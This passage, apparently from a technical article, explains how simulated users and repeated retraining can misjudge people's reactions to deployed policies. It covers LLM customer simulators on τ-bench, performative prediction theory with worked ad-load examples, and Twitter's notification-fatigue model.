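To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into one index from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how customers share information, how they ask for or give clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent match those from people.

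For each behaviour, if *M* is how often the model does something and *H* is how often people do it, the similarity is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index. When the researchers compared one group of participants with another, people scored 92.7, which is roughly the highest score one could expect. DeepSeek-V3.1 was weakest on communication style, where it scored 45 and people scored 87.

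The index gives communication style, which includes how often customers use dashes, the same weight as agreement on whether the agent succeeds, so a score of 76 doesn't mean that 76 per cent of the simulator's forecasts are right. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 overall, but on tasks of similar difficulty its success rates differed from people's by an average of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Someone who wants to forecast success rates is better off looking at that difference separately.

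Success is also hard to define. People said the agent had succeeded in 71 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those it marked as successes. Using a language model to rate the conversations doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did for human-likeness, and higher for willingness to use it again, but slightly underestimated how often it had completed the task.

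Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This one small trial doesn't rule out better instructions, but it shows that correcting one habit can make others worse.

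### Newer models and other limits

The models in the τ-bench study are no longer the latest, so a current model might well score higher than 76. The study's models range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with open models such as Kimi K2.5.

Newer models in the study did not always score higher, however. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, while Google's fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-6 models in the shopping benchmark are a generation newer than GPT-5.1, and they exaggerated the effect of the new ranking by 58 and 115 per cent. That benchmark used a different task and measure, so its results can't be compared directly with the τ-bench scores, but they give no reason to assume that a more capable model necessarily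 simulates users more accurately.

The human data has limits too. The participants were paid to play a customer, all lived in the United States, and had no real flight or refund at stake. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants played their part badly. Real customers who misread a question or forget what they ordered may therefore be even harder to serve than these participants.

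The main comparison also used only one agent, so it shows that simulated customers can inflate an agent's success rate, but not that they would rank several agents wrongly. If a simulator added 14 points to every agent's score, the best agent would still come first. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

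### No test of behaviour months after launch

None of these four studies tested whether a simulator could predict how the same people would behave months after a launch. YouTube Music's new users saw the artist list once. The τ-bench participants took part in isolated conversations. Zhao and colleagues don't say how long their live A/B test ran. Alibaba's live comparison of the simulator-trained policy with the one trained on real records lasted seven days. Pandora's listeners, by contrast, took 12 to 15 months to react fully to a change in the number of ads.

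A simulator could therefore pass all of these tests and still miss most of a slow reaction. The direction of the error isn't obvious either. Someone who deals with the same customer-service agent every month might become more like the simulated customers by learning to put all the details in the first message, or less like them by learning to demand a human employee straight away.

### Comparing learning methods instead of forecasting results

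A more modest use of simulation is to compare learning methods rather than forecast how a particular policy will perform. In this approach, engineers use a simulator to find out which training procedure learns quickly and reliably, then use that procedure to train the real policy on live data. The simulated click counts can be wrong, as long as the errors affect the competing methods about equally.

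Mou and colleagues' work gives some support for this. They compared their training method with the standard one in an artificial market of 100 advertisers, which was too small to forecast results on Alibaba's platform of about a million. Over 100 random starting points, their method gave much steadier results while keeping average performance high. In live tests with ten starting points, policies trained with their method won more value than those trained with the standard one in nine cases. The comparison of methods held up in the live system, although the detailed simulator built from real logs had failed to rank the ten policies. This is only one case, and the researchers were testing their own method.

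The approach fails if the simulator's errors favour one method over another, and ignoring users' reactions can easily do this. Suppose one method quickly finds the setting with the most clicks, while another changes the number of ads slowly and measures how users respond after each step. The fast method will always win if the simulated users never tire of ads, but the slow method may do better with real users, who learn to ignore them. A fair comparison would need simulated users who adapt, and the result could depend on how strongly they adapt.

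## Does retraining on new logs solve the problem?

When a deployed model's forecasts go wrong, engineers usually retrain it on new logs. This works well for outside changes, such as a new holiday season, as long as they don't come too fast. It also reduces errors in states that used to be rare in the logs and have become common. Users' reactions are harder to correct for by retraining, because the new logs show how people behave under the current policy, and they would have adapted differently under another one.

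### Retraining in the ad-load example

The engineers of the website that can show one to five ads a page chose five because their simulator assumed visitors' attention would stay at 1. After several months with five ads, attention has settled at 0.4, so each ad brings 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 clicks per page. The engineers refit the simulator to the new logs, which again include one-day tests of the other ad loads. A day is too short for attention to recover, so the refitted simulator predicts 0.02 clicks per ad at every ad load.

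| Ads per page | Original forecast of clicks per page | Refitted forecast | Long-run clicks per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The forecast for five ads is now exactly right. It is also still the highest forecast, so the engineers keep showing five ads, and refitting the simulator next year will change nothing. A dashboard that compares forecasts with actual clicks will show no error, even though showing three ads would bring 20 per cent more clicks.

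The remaining errors are all in forecasts for policies the site isn't using. The refitted simulator predicts half the true figure for three ads because it treats visitors as if they would stay as inattentive with three ads as they are with five. The engineers won't discover this error by checking forecasts, since they never run three ads for long enough.

The refitted simulator captures only one of the two effects of showing more ads. At five ads, a small increase in the ad load adds clicks at a rate of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per added ad. It also lowers attention to all the ads on the page, which removes clicks at a rate of 0.05 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.05 per added ad. The true slope is therefore −0.03, but the refitted simulator includes only the +0.02. An engineer who compared the old logs with the new ones could see that clicks per ad had fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, and might guess why. Ordinary retraining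 rules out this comparison when it replaces the old logs.

### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) provides the standard terms for this problem. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

The paper writes a model's settings as θ, and the data that result from deploying it as *D*(θ). The function *D* is the environment map. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly model θ does on a data point *z*, there are two natural things to look for:

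- A stable model θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data from *D*(θ_S). The data stay fixed while θ varies.
- A performatively optimal model θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data from *D*(θ). The data change along with θ.

The website's loss is the negative of the number of clicks. Showing five ads is stable, while showing either three or four is performatively optimal.

A performatively optimal model is optimal only for the chosen loss, and may be bad for the people concerned. *Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to a bank. Suppose that 70 per cent of a risky group and 30 per cent of a safe group would default if the bank gave everyone the same score, and that each ten points the bank adds to a group's predicted risk raise its actual default rate by two points. The stable model correctly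 predicts that 75 per cent of the risky group will default. The performatively optimal model predicts 83 per cent, but 77 per cent default. Its predictions are less accurate, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because they push each group's default rate further from 50 per cent, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

### When repeated retraining converges

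On the website, retraining settles immediately because five ads win at every level of attention above zero. In most problems the best choice depends on how people have reacted. Suppose the site deducts a penalty for crowded pages, perhaps because they load slowly, and scores an ad load *a* as

score = 0.05 × *a* × *s* − 0.00625 × *a*²,

where *s* is attention as before. Let *a* take fractional values, as an average over many pages. For any fixed attention the best ad load is 4*s*. Since attention settles at 1.4 − 0.2*a*, each round of retraining replaces *a* with

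4 × (1.4 − 0.2*a*) = 5.6 − 0.8*a*.

Starting from two ads, the engineers move to 4.0, then 2.4, 3.7, 2.7 and 3.5, and the distance from 3.11 shrinks by a fifth in every round. Showing too many ads tires visitors, which lowers the optimum in the next simulator, while showing too few lets their attention recover, which raises it.

The main theorem of *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which this always happens. It uses three numbers:

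- Reaction strength, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes: *W*(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here *W* is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. On the website, ε is the 0.2 of attention lost per extra ad.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point changes by one unit. The same limit applies when θ changes by one unit.
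- Strong convexity, written μ here, is the least rate at which the slope of the loss increases as θ moves. If μ is large, the loss has a sharply defined minimum, and if μ is zero it may be a flat line.

If *G*(θ) is the model obtained by retraining after θ has been deployed, then

‖*G*(θ) − *G*(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/μ) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

So if ε is less than μ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The proof runs roughly as follows:

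1. Take two models a distance Δ apart. By the definition of ε, the data they lead to differ by at most εΔ.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given point then differs by at most βεΔ between the two sets of data.
3. At the best model for one set of data, that set's slope is zero, so the other set's slope is at most βεΔ.
4. Slopes increase at a rate of at least μ, so the best model for the other set lies within βεΔ/μ.
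5. If εβ/μ is below 1, every round brings the two models closer together, and a standard result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, guarantees that they end at the same point.

In the example, μ is 0.0125 and β is 0.05, so εβ/μ = 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.0125 = 0.8, which is the shrinkage above.

Even so, convergence can take a long time. Getting from two ads to within 0.1 of the stable load takes 11 rounds. If visitors need three months to adapt after each change, this takes almost three years. If they were as slow as Pandora's listeners, it would take at least 11 years. The theorem also assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime.

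The result is also only moderately good. The original simulator's choice of four ads scores 0.020 once visitors have adapted, and the stable load scores 0.060. The two-ad page that the site started with scored 0.075, almost the highest score possible. Retraining recovers about three-quarters of the loss caused by the first simulator's choice, but the site is still worse off than if the engineers had changed nothing.

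### When the condition fails

If each extra ad reduces attention by 0.3 instead of 0.2, εβ/μ rises to 1.2. The ad load then goes from 2 to 4.0, 1.6, 4.5 and 1.0, and then alternates between five ads and one ad forever. Each new simulator fits its logs perfectly, but its forecast fails because the change it recommends drives visitors' attention to the opposite extreme.

*Performative Prediction* shows that none of the theorem's conditions can be dropped. For instance, if the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can swing between two extremes however weak the reaction is. But the paper's counterexamples are constructed, and retraining can still work when the conditions don't hold. In the original ad example, the loss isn't strongly convex, yet retraining settles in one round.

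The paper's simulation supports this conclusion. It used records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset and assumed that applicants would alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. In one set of runs, the researchers made small adjustments to the model instead of fully retraining it. These runs converged when applicants reacted weakly, even though none met the theoretical condition for that method. When applicants reacted strongly, neither method converged. The applicants' behaviour came from a formula, so the simulation tests the mathematics but not how real borrowers respond.

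Discontinuous reactions are a more serious difficulty. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students on either side get very different treatment, and their graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a student across it, so no finite ε describes the reaction.

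In an extreme version, everyone who gets help graduates and nobody else does. If the school predicts a 30 per cent chance for all its students, they all get help and they all graduate. The retrained model predicts 100 per cent, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The next model predicts zero, and the cycle starts again, because no single prediction is stable.

Several firms that retrain at the same time can also prevent one another from converging. Farina and Perdomo cite work by Narang and colleagues (2023) in which convergence requires the square root of the sum of the firms' squared εβ/μ values to be below 1. One firm with a value of 0.5 meets this condition, but five such firms together reach 1.12. Rival bidding programs in an ad auction could therefore fail to converge even if each would converge on its own.

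A cleverer search for a stable model won't generally overcome this limit. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved that once εβ/μ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and nobody knows an efficient method for either problem. This holds even if the loss is a simple quadratic and the data shift linearly. The result covers the worst case in problems with many parameters, so it is no obstacle to choosing a single ad load.

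One could instead raise μ by adding a penalty to the loss, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful solutions. On the website with the stronger reaction, quadrupling the crowding penalty makes retraining converge quickly to 1.2 ads per page. Visitors then click 0.076 times per page, whereas about 2.7 ads per page would have brought 0.107 clicks.

### How far a stable policy can be from the best one

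*Performative Prediction* also limits the distance between stable and optimal models. If *L* is the most that the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit, then

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2*L*ε / μ.

This is reassuring when the reaction is weak, because the two models are then nearly the same. On the website with the crowding penalty, *L* is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the limit is 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.0125 = 8 ads. That limit is useless because the page holds at most five ads, and the actual distance is just under one. If the reaction were a tenth as strong, the limit would be 0.8 ads and the actual distance about 0.3.

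The limit requires strong convexity. Without it, a stable policy can be the worst one available. Farina and Perdomo cite examples of this from earlier papers, and a small change to the original ad example produces another. If each extra ad lowers attention by 0.3 and there is no crowding penalty, five ads are still stable. But they bring 0.025 clicks per page in the long run, fewer than any other ad load and a quarter of what the site got with two ads.

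### Decisions taken in sequence

Unlike a model that predicts each student's graduation once, an ad server makes many decisions about the same person, and each decision affects what happens next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to repeated decisions like these. In this version, deploying a policy π changes both the rewards *r*_π and the transition probabilities *P*_π. Let *V*(π′ | π) be the value of following policy π′ in the environment that π has produced. A policy π is stable if no π′ has *V*(π′ | π) greater than *V*(π | π), and performatively optimal if no π′ has *V*(π′ | π′) greater than *V*(π | π).

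Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a problem that has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy chooses *a* with probability *p*, the reward is ½ − ε*p* for *a* and ½ + ε*p* for *b*. Always choosing *b* is stable and gives a reward of ½ each time. Choosing *a* a quarter of the time gives an average reward of ½ + ε/8, because sometimes choosing *a* raises the reward for *b*. If ε is 0.2, the gain is 5 per cent. Retraining will never produce this better policy, since the reward for *a* is never higher than the reward for *b* in any set of logs.

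Sequences also make convergence harder to prove. When transition probabilities change, so does the set of state distributions that any policy could achieve, so both the target and the range of possible solutions move in each round. Mandal and colleagues dealt with this by describing a policy through its occupancy measure *d*, which gives the expected discounted number of times that each action is taken in each state. They then subtracted a penalty of (λ/2)‖*d*‖² from the reward, which favours policies that spread their visits evenly. Retraining converges if

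λ > 12*S*^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5*S*ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where *S* is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the reaction strengths of the rewards and the transition probabilities, and γ is the discount factor.

With ten states, γ at 0.9 and both reaction strengths at only 0.001, this requirement means that λ has to exceed 197,000. If there are two actions and no reward is above 1, a policy's total reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 490,000. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty will practically ignore the reward. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the required λ 10,000 times larger. Mandal and colleagues show that the result is approximately stable for the original problem too, but with a penalty this large the approximation is likely to be poor. The constants come from a worst-case proof, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem can't be used to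 work out how much smaller.

Their guarantee for limited data also requires coverage. After each deployment, the engineers see the new environment only through the deployed policy, so they learn little about states that policy rarely visits. The problem of rare states therefore returns with each round of retraining.

### Slow reactions and changes from outside

So far, people have finished reacting before each round of retraining. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) studied reactions that take longer. As Farina and Perdomo describe their model, the data in round *t* are

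*D*_t = (1 − α)*D*_(t−1) + α*D*(θ_t),

so people move a fraction α of the way towards their final behaviour in each round. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Rank and colleagues (2024) likewise let the environment of a reinforcement learner adjust gradually.

Retraining can be more stable when users adapt slowly. If the engineers at the site that alternated between one ad and five now retrain every four weeks, when visitors are halfway to their new level of attention, the ad load goes from 2 to 4.0, 2.8 and 2.92, and then stays at about 2.91. The next simulator doesn't overcorrect because attention has fallen only part of the way at each retraining. The engineers could get a similar effect by waiting for visitors to adapt fully and then moving only halfway to each newly recommended ad load.

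Frequent retraining still doesn't solve the problem, because the ad load settles at the stable value, which is about one ad too many. Where the best choice doesn't depend on attention, as on the original website, a slow reaction only delays the loss.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine users' reactions with changes that the policy doesn't cause. In their model, a share *w* of the data comes from an outside source, such as the season or the wider market, and the remaining share reacts to the policy. The condition for retraining to work becomes

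ε < μ / ((1 − *w*)β).

Data that the deployed policy doesn't affect therefore help retraining converge. If a fifth of page views come from first-time visitors, who have had no chance to tire of the site's ads, εβ/μ is effectively multiplied by 0.8. On the site that kept alternating, this would lower it from 1.2 to 0.96, just low enough for convergence.

But the outside share may change over time, which moves the stable policy too. Lee and Zrnic show that the total loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable policy, grows with the total distance that policy has moved. Retraining keeps up well with slow seasonal change but poorly with abrupt swings. Even when it keeps up, it follows the stable policy rather than the best one.

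### Mixtures of policies

If no single model is stable, a random mixture of several may be. In the extreme school example, the engineers can train on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round. About half of those students graduated, so the predictions approach 50 per cent, and small differences between successive models determine whether students get help. Choosing at random among these models gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single prediction would have had a noticeably lower error on the data these models produced.

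Farina and Perdomo proved that this works for any no-regret algorithm, however people react. Such an algorithm updates a model round by round, and its average regret per round approaches zero. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. If the total regret after *T* rounds is *R*, a uniform mixture of the *T* models is stable to within *R*/*T*.

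The proof is short because no-regret guarantees hold even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model. They therefore also hold if the data come from people reacting to the model. Averaging over the rounds is the same as averaging over the mixture, apart from sampling noise that cancels out.

However, a mixture doesn't improve the outcome for the original ad website. Showing five ads has the highest forecast in the old logs, the new logs and any combination of them, so a no-regret algorithm soon shows five ads almost every time. Randomising makes stability possible where it wasn't before, but a stable mixture can be as far from the best policy as a stable single policy.

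The number of deployments needed can also be an obstacle. For a general convex loss, getting within 0.01 of stability may take on the order of 10,000 deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs roughly *n* × log(1/error) deployments, where *n* is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 50, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Because the number grows with *n*, the method suits a small scoring formula much better than a neural network with millions of parameters.

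The paper also shows that averaging the parameters of the models in a suitable mixture gives a single stable model if εβ/μ is at most 1. This holds even when εβ/μ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

All this work assumes that people react to the particular model drawn for them. That may be reasonable for students, who each get one prediction. But if a website drew a new ad load every day, its visitors would get used to the average. The website could come closer to meeting the assumption by keeping each visitor on one ad load for months. Mandal makes the same assumption and says that a reaction to the mixture as a whole would need a different environment map.

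### Local and global stability

Mixtures are less powerful for sequences of decisions, as Mandal's 2026 paper shows. The reason lies in a standard formula for the difference in value between two policies in the same environment:

*V*(π′) − *V*(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ *d*′(*s*) × *A*(*s*), summed over all states *s*.

*A*(*s*) is the average gain from choosing one action in state *s* as π′ would and then returning to π. The weight *d*′(*s*) is how often π′ would visit that state. A mixture is globally stable if no alternative π′ has a positive total on average over the environments that the mixture produces. For local stability, Mandal replaces *d*′(*s*) with *d*(*s*), which is how often the deployed policy visits the state. This tests whether different actions would help in the states people are in now, but ignores that those actions would lead people to different states. For a single policy,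 it amounts to checking whether any small change would improve the policy.

Local stability turns out to need no assumption about the environment map. Mandal uses an algorithm called Hedge, which starts by choosing every action equally often in each state. After each deployment, it raises the probability of actions with high measured values, and does so faster in states that people visit often. A uniform mixture of the resulting policies has a local gap of at most

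(1 / (1 − γ)²) × √(*S* ln *A* / 2*T*),

where *A* now stands for the number of actions and *T* for the number of deployments. This falls towards zero however abruptly people react. But with ten states, five actions and γ at 0.9, bringing the gap down to 1 per cent of the highest possible value takes about eight million deployments by this formula.

Sometimes no mixture of policies is globally stable. In a version of Mandal's example, couriers pass two checkpoints and choose between two roads at each. Thieves watch whichever road the deployed policy uses more, the same one at both checkpoints, and rob half the couriers who take it. Suppose the firm mixes two policies that split couriers almost evenly between the roads, one slightly favouring the first road and the other the second. The thieves then watch each road half the time, and about 56 per cent of couriers get through (0.75²).

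Changing the choice at one checkpoint gains nothing, so the mixture is locally stable. But a courier who took the first road at both checkpoints would always get through when the thieves were watching the second road, and a quarter of the time otherwise, for an average of 62.5 per cent. The mixture therefore isn't globally stable.

This gain would disappear in practice. If the firm sent everyone down the first road, the thieves would watch it, and only 25 per cent would get through. The test for global stability evaluates each alternative without accounting for the reaction it would cause, just as the refitted simulator did with three ads. A policy that fails the test may therefore be better than the one retraining would replace it with.

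Mandal also asks how close to global stability one can get if the transition probabilities never move far. Let ε_P be the largest L1 distance between any policy's transition probabilities and some fixed reference. A version of Hedge then brings the global gap down to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, and no further by this proof. Mandal describes such a floor as unavoidable, but the evidence for that is of two kinds, and the numbers differ enormously. With γ at 0.9 and ε_P at 0.01, where the highest possible value is 10:

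| Result | Global gap | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for Hedge | At most 9 | After enough deployments |
| Limit for learners with restricted data | At least 0.011 | In the worst case, with no more than about 8,300 recorded trajectories for 20 actions |
| Limit for every mixture | At least 0.00005 | In the worst case, however much data there is |

The middle figure grows in proportion to ε_P, like the guarantee, and Mandal uses it to argue that the guarantee has the right form. But it comes from a single-decision problem in which the learner must find one unusual action among many. Local and global stability coincide when there is only one decision, so Mandal's own algorithm would close the gap there with unlimited data. The last row gives the floor that no amount of data can remove, which grows with the square of ε_P. It shows that some global gap is unavoidable in general,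 but at these values that gap would be far too small to matter. The guarantee is hardly more informative, at 9 out of a possible 10.

### Aiming for the optimum

Engineers who retrain are searching for a policy that suits its own logs, but a better aim is the policy with the best long-run results. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) developed methods for finding it. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, these methods are derivative-free, meaning that they use measured results and need no formula for how those results change with the policy. The ad website's engineers could run five ads until attention settles and record 0.10 clicks, then run four ads and record 0.12. The improvement would give them a reason to keep reducing the ad load, which no refitted simulator would have given them.

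This requires a long wait for each measurement, and more settings require more measurements. One ad load is easy to vary, but a neural network has far too many parameters to test each one this way. Mandal notes that Miller and colleagues' guarantees assume a particular form for the environment map. For example, if the engineers knew that attention fell linearly with ad load, they could find the slope by measuring at two ad loads.

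The search can also stop at a policy that isn't the best one. *Performative Prediction* shows that the long-run loss can be concave, with its low points at the ends of the range, even when the reaction is weak enough for retraining to converge. A search that moves by small improvements may then end up at the worse end. The 2025 paper *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem under a condition that Mandal calls regularizer dominance, roughly, that a penalty in the objective outweighs the reaction. As with Mandal and colleagues' λ, a penalty that large may change which policy counts as best.

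A well-chosen penalty can instead compensate for leaving out users' reaction. In the original ad example, deducting 0.005*a*² from the clicks makes the stable ad load 3.5, which is the optimum. Plain retraining with this penalty would alternate between two ads and five forever, because εβ/μ equals 1, but moving only halfway to the new ad load each time would reach 3.5 in one step. Google's deduction for ads blindness in its auction serves a similar purpose. However, the right size of the penalty depends on how much each extra ad reduces users' attention, which the engineers didn't know.

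### Using the theory when the reaction strength is unknown

An engineer can usually calculate β and μ from the loss, but ε describes how people react, so the engineer has to measure it. Measuring it requires deploying at least two policies and waiting for people to adapt to each, and by then the engineer could simply compare the policies' results. The measurement also can't confirm that the condition holds. Since ε is a limit for every pair of policies, measuring one pair shows only that ε is at least a certain size, and people might react much more strongly to another pair.

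For a neural network, ε is hard even to interpret. The definition measures the distance between models by their parameters, but users react to a model's decisions. Two networks with very different parameters can behave identically, and a small change in the parameters can alter many decisions.

Farina and Perdomo go further and call the usual restrictions on ε "patently false in practice". That is fair for systems that act on a cutoff, but too sweeping in general. Within the range Pandora tested, its listeners' average reaction to ad load was weak and showed no sign of a jump. Few firms can run an experiment as long as Pandora's to learn how their own users react. Choosing a policy without such an experiment is a separate problem that calls for sensitivity analysis.

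The theory is more useful for interpreting retraining as it happens. If εβ/μ is below 1, each round should change the policy less than the round before. In the converging example, the ad load goes from 2 to 4.0, then 2.4, then 3.68. The changes are 2, 1.6 and 1.28, each 0.8 times the last. In the example that failed to settle, the early changes grow by a factor of 1.2. An engineer can calculate these ratios without knowing ε, if people have had time to adapt and little else has changed. Growing changes are a good reason to retrain more cautiously.

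A policy that changes less with each retraining is converging, but it may still be a poor policy. On the original website, the ad load doesn't change after the first deployment and the forecasts are perfect, yet the site gets a sixth fewer clicks than it could.

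## Can a simulator be built that includes the reaction?

Engineers can include users' reaction in a simulator by adding a state variable for whatever the policy changes in people, such as attention, trust or fatigue, and a rule for updating it. This takes only a few lines of code, but the right numbers for the rule are much harder to find because ordinary logs contain so little evidence about them. Even a correct rule creates a new problem, since a policy trained in the simulator can raise its score by changing the users.

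### Adding attention to the state

On the website that can show one to five ads a page, the missing variable is visitors' attention, *s*. Suppose the engineers know that attention settles at 1.4 − 0.2*a* when pages carry *a* ads, and that it gets halfway there in four weeks. Each week it then changes by the rule

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ + 0.16 × (1.4 − 0.2*a* − *s*ₜ).

With this rule, the simulator predicts that five ads will bring 0.25 clicks per page at first, 0.175 after four weeks, 0.138 after eight and 0.10 in the long run. The original simulator predicted 0.25 at all of these times.

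The right rule doesn't help if training gives too little weight to later clicks. Five ads bring more clicks than four for the first seven weeks, so an optimiser that discounts later clicks heavily will still choose five. In this example, it chooses four only if the weekly discount factor is above about 0.94.

RecSim, a simulation toolkit from Google, includes a similar problem about clickbait. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Sim2Rec*, give its formulas. Each recommended item has a clickbait score *c* from 0 to 1, and a user's average engagement with it, using the values from their tests, is

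engagement = (14*c* + 4(1 − *c*)) × satisfaction.

Satisfaction depends on a running total *N*, which changes at each step to γ*N* − 2(*c* − 0.5), where *c* is the item's clickbait score. Clickbait lowers the total and better items raise it, and older items count for less because γ is below 1. Satisfaction is 1/(1 + e^(−*hN*)), where *h* is the user's sensitivity. If γ is 0.9 and *h* is 0.1, showing only pure clickbait yields about 6.7 at the first step but 3.8 in the long run, while showing only items with a score of 0.5 yields a steady 4.5.

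*RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) simulates product advertising. Its simulated users alternate between browsing a shop and visiting other websites, where the policy chooses which product to advertise. The experimenter can set how strongly the ads a user has already seen affect their chance of clicking the next one.

The users in both simulators are invented, and the researchers chose how strongly they react instead of measuring it. Researchers can still use these simulators to compare learning methods on users who adapt, which they can't do fairly in a simulator with fixed users. But a firm can't use them to find out how many ads its own users will tolerate.

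### Twitter's notification model

O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, fitted a rule of this kind to real logs and tested the resulting policy on live users. They studied push notifications, the messages an app displays on a phone even when the app isn't in use. A policy that counts only immediate opens will send every notification, since nobody can open one that never arrives. The harm comes later, when people start ignoring notifications or turn them off.

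The state variable is the user's streak, the number of notifications the user has just opened or ignored in a row. Someone who has opened the last three has a streak of 3. If they ignore the next one, the streak drops to −1, and then to −2 if they ignore another.

To fit the rule, the researchers split each user's history in half. The first half gave the user's normal open rate. In the second half, they calculated a factor for each streak and each of six types of user:

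*f* = notifications opened / number expected from users' normal open rates.

A factor of 0.5 means that people with that streak opened half as many notifications as usual. The model predicts whether a user will open a particular notification by multiplying *f* by *p*, the ranking system's estimate for that notification.

The policy then compares sending a notification with holding it back. Let *V*₀ be the expected discounted number of later opens if the streak stays as it is, *V*₊ the number after another open, and *V*₋ the number after another ignored notification. Sending is worthwhile if

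*f* × *p* × (1 + *V*₊ − *V*₋) > *V*₀ − *V*₋.

Suppose these values are 5.0, 5.2 and 4.9. The policy should send the notification only if the user is more than 7.7 per cent likely to open it (0.1/1.3). If streaks had no effect on later behaviour, the three values would be equal and the policy would send every notification.

The factor *f* is the weak point, because the logs came mostly from a policy that sent every notification up to a daily limit. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who opens notifications only at weekends will have long streaks of both kinds, even if no notification ever changes their habits. The researchers therefore used κ for the share of the correlation that is causal, and replaced *f* with 1 + κ(*f* − 1). If *f* is 0.5, a κ of 0.2 raises it to 0.9, which makes the effect weaker. They couldn't determine κ from the logs, so they tried several values on live users.

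The test lasted 33 days. The table compares each policy with Twitter's existing one, which sent a notification if its estimated chance of being opened passed a fixed threshold:

| Policy | Change in daily limit | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0 | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Streak model, κ = 0.4 | 0 | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
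| Streak model, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

With κ at 0.2, the streak model sent fewer notifications than the existing policy and still brought in slightly more daily users. This is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show that the model predicted people's reaction correctly. Sending everything brought in even more daily users. It also produced more opens (the product of the two middle columns), about 2.8 per cent above the existing policy, compared with 1.7 per cent for the streak model. If people do learn to ignore notifications, sending everything should eventually fall behind, but the test may have been too short to show this.

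The test also does not identify the true κ. The three versions differed in their daily limits as well as in κ, and a policy can do well with the wrong κ if its other settings happen to compensate.

*Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a poster on the same work, adds a version tuned to the types of user for whom the model worked well. This version raised daily users by 2.3 per cent, but it sent 18 per cent more notifications, and the share of notifications opened fell by 13 per cent. That looks much more like the result of sending everything than of avoiding fatigue, so the gain is weak evidence for the model of streaks.

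The model also doesn't account for attention recovering during a break. The streak stays the same while the system sends nothing, so the model predicts that someone who has ignored ten notifications will be just as inattentive after a month without any. But opening a single notification resets the streak to zero. Real attention probably recovers more gradually, but logs from a policy that rarely stopped sending would contain few long breaks that could show this.

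### What data the rule needs

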